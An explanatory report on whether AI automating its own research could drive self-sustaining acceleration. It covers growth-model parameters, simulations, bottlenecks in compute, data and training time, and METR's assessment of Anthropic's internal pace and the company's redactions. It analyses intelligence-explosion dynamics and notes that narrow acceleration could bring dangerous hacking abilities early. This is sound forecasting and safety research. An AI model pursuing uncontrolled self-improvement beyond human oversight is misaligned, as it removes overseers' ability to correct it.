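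| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Some past gains depended on access to ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Companies will have found many of the easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is above the threshold of 1, but it depends on several judgements, any of which could have moved it below. The adjustment for larger hardware, for example, comes from comparing two estimates of progress in image recognition, one with a doubling time of nine months and the other with a doubling time of 16 months. The second step assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as quadrupling the number of AI researchers. Counting only the savings from running models more efficiently gives an r between 1 and 2.

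Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate follows directly from that choice, since 58% of the range on that scale lies above 1.

More recent work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, however, suggests that acceleration is less likely. According to Noahpinion, they estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This doesn't rule out acceleration, because every estimate in this section already assumes that ideas get harder to find (β above zero). Acceleration depends on whether AI's contribution grows fast enough to make up for that.

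Better analysis of the same history may not settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, based on changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, they suggest replacing some of the people with AI workers. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. These studies require no new theory, but they do require the companies' cooperation.

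### A simulation of full automation

Even if we knew r, we would not know how much progress AI could make before the acceleration ended. Davidson and Houlden simulated this progress, starting from the day a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant from then on and include no pauses for safety checks or legal review.

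The model splits research effort into AI labour and computing power for experiments, and gives each an exponent of 0.5. Because the computing power doesn't grow, only half of the effort benefits from the feedback, so r becomes 0.5·λ/β. With the central values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last.

The other inputs matter at least as much. One is the immediate speed-up from automation, which they estimate at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers told them overall progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times, and a simple economic model gave 15 times for software. If software had been doubling every three months, an eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to about 11 days.

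Another input is how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and they assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take about 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then be a 10,000-fold gain. They add gains beyond the human brain from better data and learning methods, for a total improvement of between 10^6 and 10^16 times. They describe much of this as guesswork.

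In the model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. A run that starts with r = 1.2 therefore stops accelerating when r reaches 1, after a sixth of the doublings between its start and the ceiling. Progress then slows, though it may still be extremely fast.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation with many random combinations of inputs and got these probabilities:

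| Overall AI progress, measured at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

These figures reflect both the initial speed-up and the feedback. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. A company whose software progress became six times faster and stayed at that pace would achieve this in a year. Their range for the initial speed-up gives about a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold, almost the same as the 57% in the table. Over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

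The feedback makes more difference over four months. If the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up, three years of progress in that time would require a speed-up of 18 times, and the paper's range of estimates gives only a 21% chance of that. The simulation, which includes the feedback, gives a 41% chance. So the model supports a real possibility of very short bursts, but its best-known result depends mostly on the size of the initial speed-up.

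In one variation, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year rose to 32%, largely because Davidson and Houlden also used a higher r and a more distant ceiling for the earlier starting date.

### A test based on current AI

Instead of assuming full automation, Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the feedback is now. The simple model assumes that research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. They replaced this assumption with two quantities that researchers can at least try to measure: how much better algorithms raise a model's ECI score, and how much each ECI point raises research productivity. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

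r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (rise in ECI from better algorithms) > 1

For the first factor, they used estimates that algorithmic efficiency had roughly tripled each year, and that the number of researchers and the supply of AI chips had each grown about as fast. These estimates put r at 1.

The third factor comes from how ECI scores rise with training compute. The estimate is 6.5, assuming that an efficiency gain raises scores as much as the same proportional increase in compute. This means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

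The product exceeds 1 if the middle factor is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. At 15%, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency roughly double research effort, as the simple model assumed.

A rough estimate of the current value comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 ECI points higher. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold rise comes to about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, so the feedback would need to be about 1.8 times stronger to sustain acceleration by itself.

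Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People tend to misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and even an accurate estimate would cover only people's own work, not the experiments that run on the company's chips. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times.

The productivity gain per point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If productivity rose by only 30% over the first eight points and then tripled over the next eight, the average gain would still be about 9% per point, but the latest gain would be about 14%, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

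The result is just as sensitive to r. Published estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency include threefold for the main training stage alone and tenfold for all improvements together. The ECI study's central estimate was sixfold. The table shows the product of the three factors under each estimate, assuming research effort tripled each year. A product above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

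| Rise in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 10 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 times | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 |

With the most generous inputs, the feedback is already past the threshold, but that combination of inputs is unlikely. The survey figure is too high, and research effort may recently have grown much more than threefold a year, which would make r lower than the right-hand column assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal use of coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation gives good reason to think that the feedback was below the threshold in mid-2026, but it can't show that it was far below.

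### Why Naam thinks the gap is larger

Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, reached a more sceptical conclusion in September 2026. He estimated that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which means a product of 0.1 to 0.2 in the formula above, compared with 0.56. He expects AI to automate its own development eventually, but doubts that even this would cause a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough.

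Much of the disagreement is about how to measure AI's help with research. Anthropic's staff felt that AI had raised their productivity fourfold. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, emphasises output instead. At OpenAI, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process) used per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If research productivity had risen 1.6-fold over the 16 ECI points, the product would be 0.19 and the feedback about five times too weak, which is the lower end of Naam's range.

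The number of experiments isn't an ideal measure either. Chips limit how many experiments a company can run, so better AI may improve the choice of experiments, which a simple count would miss. But the 1.6 figure comes from counting experiments that were actually run, and it is within the range that technical workers gave METR. The true figure could well be between 1.6 and 4, which would make the feedback between about two and five times too weak if r is 1.

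Naam also expects less from large numbers of AI researchers working in parallel. As he describes it, Eth and Davidson's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as much research. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes an even larger effect, with software improving about 2.6 times as fast when research labour doubles. Naam points to experiments with teams of AI agents, in which each doubling of the team raised the difficulty of the problems it could solve by the same small amount or less. If research worked that way, λ would shrink towards zero as the workforce grew, while each further doubling of efficiency would still require a fixed percentage more research. The feedback would therefore have to weaken, however many AI copies a company could run.

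That is a strong argument against expecting runaway progress just from adding more AI researchers. It applies less well to progress that comes from making each one more capable, which the ECI calculation is meant to measure. Most of the evidence on teams also concerns how hard a problem they can solve, rather than how quickly they work. Part of AI research involves many separate experiments and small optimisations, and Naam accepts that parallel agents can finish such work faster.

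The difference between the two estimates matters even if both are right that the threshold is some way off. Below the threshold, the feedback still amplifies the effect of growth in staff and computing power. If those inputs keep growing steadily and r is 1, the Jones equation gives a long-run growth rate of 1/(1 − product) times what it would be without feedback. With a product of 0.56, AI's contribution would eventually more than double the growth rate. With Naam's figures, it would raise the rate by between 11% and 25%. Either way, if staff and computing power stopped growing, the growth rate would fall towards zero, though strong feedback would make it start higher and fall more slowly.

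## What could weaken or strengthen the feedback

If AI took over all AI research, labour would no longer be scarce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, while leading companies employ thousands. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens the company can generate in a day by the about 500,000 a model uses to do a day of human research. The result could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than current models. If r also stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, the range they take from past data, and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

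Besides AI labour, research needs chips for experiments, data to train on and time for each training run to finish, and some of it may still need people. The cheaper AI labour becomes, the more these other needs limit progress. But companies with better AI can afford more chips and data, which strengthens the feedback.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it. If a company's AI workforce grows tenfold while its chips stay the same, each AI researcher can run only a tenth as many experiments. How much this slows research depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, for example by ruling out bad ideas in advance or by learning as much from a smaller test.

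Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company will raise its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula to combine them:

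F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows how research effort changes when only the number of AI researchers grows, if γ is 0.5 and K and L both start at 1.

| Growth in AI researchers | Substitutes (σ = 2) | In between (σ = 1) | Complements (σ = 0.5) |
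| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

If the inputs are complements, ten times as many researchers produce 1.8 times the research effort, and even an unlimited number could only double it. Automation could still give a one-off boost, but it could not lead to self-sustaining acceleration unless a fixed human staff could already have achieved that alone, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the inputs are substitutes, acceleration requires r above 1, as in the simpler model. At σ = 1, the case Davidson and Houlden assumed in their simulation, only labour's share of the effort benefits from the feedback.

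Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. The more strongly companies shifted towards it, the better it must substitute for labour. The 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, well into the range for substitutes.

That calculation assumes that an operation on a chip is equally useful however large the leading models are, but researchers may learn little about a huge model from an experiment on a tiny one. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Because those models grew quickly, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power,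 as they would if researchers could not do without it. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

Neither version is reliable. If the first were right, allowing for the size of leading models should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. The second rests on very weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-full-size experiments was constant, although the second version is supposed to measure the effect of changes in that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite another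 estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of R&D computing power and final training runs 10%. The method uses only changes over time, so a wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant. But when two figures for one company in one year are so far apart, there is little reason to trust that it was. Whitfill and Wu are both among those who now call the findings inconclusive.

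Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could make this more accurate. It would have to keep improving, though. A company that can test ideas at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that number then stays fixed while AI labour keeps growing. More efficient algorithms do not solve this by themselves, because they help the small experiment and the full-size model equally. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Some researchers saw it as an engineering problem that more building would solve, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

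A shortage of chips could also make good algorithms less useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. With training compute fixed at 100 units, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect. The real relationship may be much less rigid. Past algorithms may have worked best in large models because companies expected to keep building larger ones and had little reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

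### Tasks that still need people

Human judgement could become the bottleneck if AI handles most research but not all of it. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), concludes that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and how much the remaining tasks hold up the rest. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of research tasks in unlimited amounts. If every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, research can go at most ten times faster, because the human staff can concentrate on the last tenth. The ceiling is higher if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61 between tasks, which puts the ceiling at about 370 times.

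The ceiling rises whenever AI learns another task, so acceleration can begin before AI can do everything. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration requires AI both to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough and to become cheaper to run fast enough on the tasks it already does. If AI gets cheaper but learns no new tasks, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of research. If it learns new tasks but never gets cheaper, a company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks while ideas get harder to find.

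Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's data. He treats a model's time horizon as the longest research task it can do, and takes the mix of short and long tasks from METR's set. On that basis, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After leaving out the growth that came from more computing power, he finds that automation is 3.45 times as fast as acceleration requires. Efficiency only just exceeds the rate required, at 1.07 times. Better algorithms cut the cost of running AI on a fixed task by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold.

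He then varied all these inputs across 200,000 simulated cases. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, and only automation in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published estimates, and his model also leaves out computing power for experiments. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, which is the more robust finding.

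This is some reason to think that human judgement won't be the main obstacle, but the argument depends heavily on task length. Deciding which experiment to run next may take an expert a minute and still be harder for an AI than a day of coding. METR's neatly specified tasks include little work of that kind. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports that both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to have more trouble coming up with research ideas than carrying them out. One participant argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter a great deal, which makes good taste valuable and hard to learn. The evidence on current models is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI sometimes predicted better than people which research ideas would succeed, but they note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in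 hours or days.

### Data

Even with plenty of researchers and chips, a company could run short of training data. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will not supply new data fast enough to sustain even the current pace of AI improvement. In mathematics and programming, AI companies have partly got around this by having models generate attempts that a computer can check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the disagreement over how far that approach can go.

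Davidson expects AI researchers to find much more efficient ways of learning, because people show that it is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than Waymo needed for its cars. An AI that learned so efficiently might need only a small sample of human work in each new field. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because running a huge cluster of chips or coordinating dozens of research projects takes knowledge that people have never written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more time learning how to use the results. He thinks delays like these could add several years to the process.

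Reed's objection is strongest for skills like manufacturing chips or running a company for decades, and weaker for much of AI research, where an AI can change training code, run it and measure the result. But progress there still depends on scarce experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments in which AI models learn by trial and error, told Transformer that he can hire only so many top specialists to design attacks on AI systems, and that rushing the work produces "slop". AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use around 20% of their computing power to generate data.

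Data could also distort the estimates of r. If much of the progress credited to better algorithms came from better data, which companies paid experts to produce, AI researchers working alone might not be able to repeat it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge that claims most algorithmic progress came from better data. They also cite an earlier study that found most algorithmic progress had the same effect as adding data, in which case better algorithms could make up for a shortage of data.

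### Training time and the limits of parallel work

A leading model can take three months or more to train. Better algorithms could shorten training, but a company may use the efficiency gain to train a better model instead. If efficiency rises tenfold, it can train an equally good model in nine days or a better one in three months. It can also keep improving a model after the main training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these approaches can go. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson name months-long training and fixed computing power as the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, and expect both to slow progress.

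*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that research in general has a similar problem. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. With the tools available at any moment, only so many people or AIs can do useful work at once. Standard growth models ignore this limit by assuming that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. A simulator that lets engineers test many changes at the same time raises the limit, as does software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

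Whether progress accelerates then depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as available research effort, the standard models' conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but not keep it rising. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for acceleration in Trammell's model, but not sufficient.

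AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without any training, so Trammell thinks the switch to AI could raise the limit a great deal, but only once. Copies also share biases, which makes a large group less useful than its size suggests, though he expects developers to make them more varied in time. A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, suggested that a company could go from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times by running "only" a million copies. That makes coordination easier but doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. If a project alternates a week of thinking with a week of experiments, thinking 100 times as fast cuts the fortnight by slightly less than half.

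Hardly anyone has measured these limits. The experiments with agent teams that Naam cites suggest that extra agents often add little today, but they don't show how quickly that will change. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of nanoGPT, for a fixed time and recording when the extra agents start duplicating each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast the limit is moving.

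### Growth spurts

AI could also speed up one part of model training and leave another almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two parts, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Each fraction is an amount of resources required. Suppose 1/A1 is 10 units and AI cannot reduce it, while 1/A2 starts at 90 units and AI repeatedly halves it.

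| Times A2 has doubled | Total cost (1/A) | Overall efficiency compared with the start | Gain from the latest doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 55 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 69% |
| 3 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 53% |
| 5 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 22% |
| 10 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 1% |

If each doubling of A2 came sooner than the last, overall efficiency could accelerate for a while, but it could never rise more than tenfold. Progress would then stall unless AI also began to improve the other part.

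Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as when engineers make an existing model run faster. They expect it to help less with new model architectures, where checking takes far more. Judging whether a surge will last therefore requires knowing which parts of the work AI is improving, as well as how fast the total is rising.

### Acceleration in tasks that are easy to check

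AI could get better at AI research much faster than it gets better at anything else. The feedback depends only on the skills that help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these skills narrow capabilities, and those that raise economic output broad capabilities. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 10% less time than the last but adds 20% less to broad capabilities. Algorithms then improve faster and faster, while the monthly gain in broad capabilities shrinks by about 11% with each doubling.

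A shortage of data outside programming and mathematics could cause such a split. Self-driving cars took decades to develop because safety and practical problems limited how quickly each version could learn on real roads, whereas AlphaZero mastered chess in about four hours by playing against itself. Benchmark progress has also sped up mainly where a computer can check the answer, which fits a split. But the split might not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI built to optimise benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

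Chan and colleagues think society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in a few areas long before it did so in general. Computer security is an exception, because a program can quickly check whether an attack works. A narrow acceleration could therefore bring dangerous hacking abilities early, even if AI's effect on most jobs grew no faster than before.

### Feedback through revenue and investment

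The calculations so far hold computing power fixed. But better models bring in revenue and investment, which companies spend on chips, data and experiments that help produce the next models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year, although outside investment still pays for most of the companies' spending. These loops could produce acceleration even if the software feedback were too weak to do so alone. The acceleration would not be strictly self-sustaining, because it would depend on a growing supply of chips.

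Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek derived the condition for this wider kind of acceleration in a 2026 paper on innovation networks. They consider how strongly each input, such as algorithms, chips or data, speeds up the growth of each of the others. Growth accelerates if raising all the inputs together by about 1%, in the right proportions, makes them accumulate more than 1% faster.

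For AI, Cunningham and colleagues reduce this to a sum. They assume that a 1% rise in output buys 1% more investment in each input, so the software feedback and the loops through money must add up to more than 1. If the software feedback is 0.56, as they estimate from the survey of Anthropic's staff, the loops through money must add more than 0.44. If it is 0.19, as OpenAI's count of experiments implies, they must add more than 0.81.

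Nobody has good estimates of money's contribution to the feedback. The loop through the whole economy looks weak so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The loop through AI companies' own budgets is already operating, but more slowly than software feedback because factories and data centres take years to build.

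In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years, meaning that the model's equations reach infinity. The model assumes that software research is fully automated from the start, with no tasks that still need people. Like the other growth models Trammell criticises, it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year. The simulation is better evidence that small amounts of automation across the economy can matter a great deal than that dramatic change will come within six years.

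### Chips, electricity and capital

Money strengthens the feedback only as fast as companies can turn it into working chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, while the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both rates continued, the share of the world's capacity needed for the largest training run would grow by a fifth to a half each year. Companies can make up some of the difference by training for longer, but eventually training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips.

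Those chips also need electricity and data centres. Local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. Legal limits on chips would add to these obstacles.

Capital may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are already investing a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. If spending started at 1% of GDP and tripled every year, it would reach 81% after four years, so growth at that rate must end soon unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Falling chip prices would help, because the same budget would buy more computing power each year. But investment could slow long before it reached that limit, since AI companies' budgets depend mostly on what investors expect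 future models to earn. Cunningham and colleagues think that even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue growth and leave companies with less to spend on the next generation of chips.

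## Evidence from inside AI companies

Outsiders have to guess at most of the quantities that determine how strong the feedback is, but AI companies can look some of them up, such as how good their unreleased models are, how many experiments they run and how much work their staff hand to AI. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study records of this kind. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from AI.

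### How METR did the assessment

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers, estimates of algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

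The most valuable records concerned unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place each model on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most employees got access to it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

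The public record alone fits a one-time jump at Mythos, but Brinsa reports that a lasting change in the trend looks more plausible when these models are included.

### Anthropic's version of the capabilities index

METR's main published measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version can include models that nobody outside the company can test, and Todd suspects it contains more coding and agentic tasks than the original.

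Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR describes this as about two years of progress in one. If the index tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, as Epoch AI's does, a time horizon that used to double every six months would now double in a little over three months.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Different assumptions gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

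| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

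The figure of 1.4 for all developers is the hardest to reconcile with the headline claim. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic might also have been catching up with its rivals, which would make its progress look faster than the field's.

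METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal growth rate were 30% higher than METR's baseline, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.5.

The index also mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. Both are reasons for caution in using it to judge progress in general. But METR also notes that its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further recently and the index has sometimes understated growth in what models can do in the real world.

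METR's staff initially expected diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power to prevent a marked acceleration unless some other input grew a great deal. Zvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The finding is therefore unlikely to be wishful thinking by the evaluators, although the public version omits most of the evidence that changed their minds.

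### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast as before, AI contributes 0.8 times the old pace, and progress without it would still be 1.2 times as fast as before. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI contributes about 0.24 times the old pace.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the faster progress. Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before progress sped up, and that growth did not accelerate enough to explain the change. A company can also make faster progress by spending more on staff, data and chips for experiments, but there is little public evidence about their effect. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

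Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas now that AI writes the code. This could plausibly explain faster progress even if AI can't run a research project alone. METR found that staff still do most research with AI as an assistant. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers reported early "signs of life".

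AI's share of the acceleration has also changed over time. METR thinks other causes played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025. If AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, either those causes have faded and AI has replaced them, or AI has increased the pace further. The second would be much stronger evidence of growing feedback, but a single average for the whole year does not show which happened.

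METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant ones in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. This is evidence against the most pessimistic estimates of how much a chip shortage would slow research, at least while Anthropic's chip supply keeps growing. METR puts little weight on the finding because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it saw more detailed information.

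### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where the cuts affected its conclusions but not what was removed.

According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this material to estimate the returns to research, r, for a real company. Publishing it would have let other researchers try to settle the argument, though they might not have succeeded, since METR says that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own team disagreed about it.

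Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. He wrote in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the cuts made them harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a good reason to hide which methods worked, but a weaker reason to hide totals such as the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, because a total gives a rival much less to copy.

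McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. Moving chips from safety to capabilities could speed up capability research without any help from AI, so the check might have tested METR's explanation. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR points out that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A company in that position may want investors to hear that its models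 are improving quickly, although METR kept control of its own conclusions.

An earlier document shows what readers can miss when a company publishes only part of its evidence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's public account in August was that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific significance, but two was the level Anthropic's policy had singled out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July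 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Counting code

Companies publish some simpler figures themselves, mostly about programming. Anthropic's August report credited Claude with a "large majority" of the code that went into its products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this came about. In 2021 staff wrote their own code. From 2023 they copied short pieces from chatbots, and by 2025 agents could write and edit whole files. Today's agents run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024.

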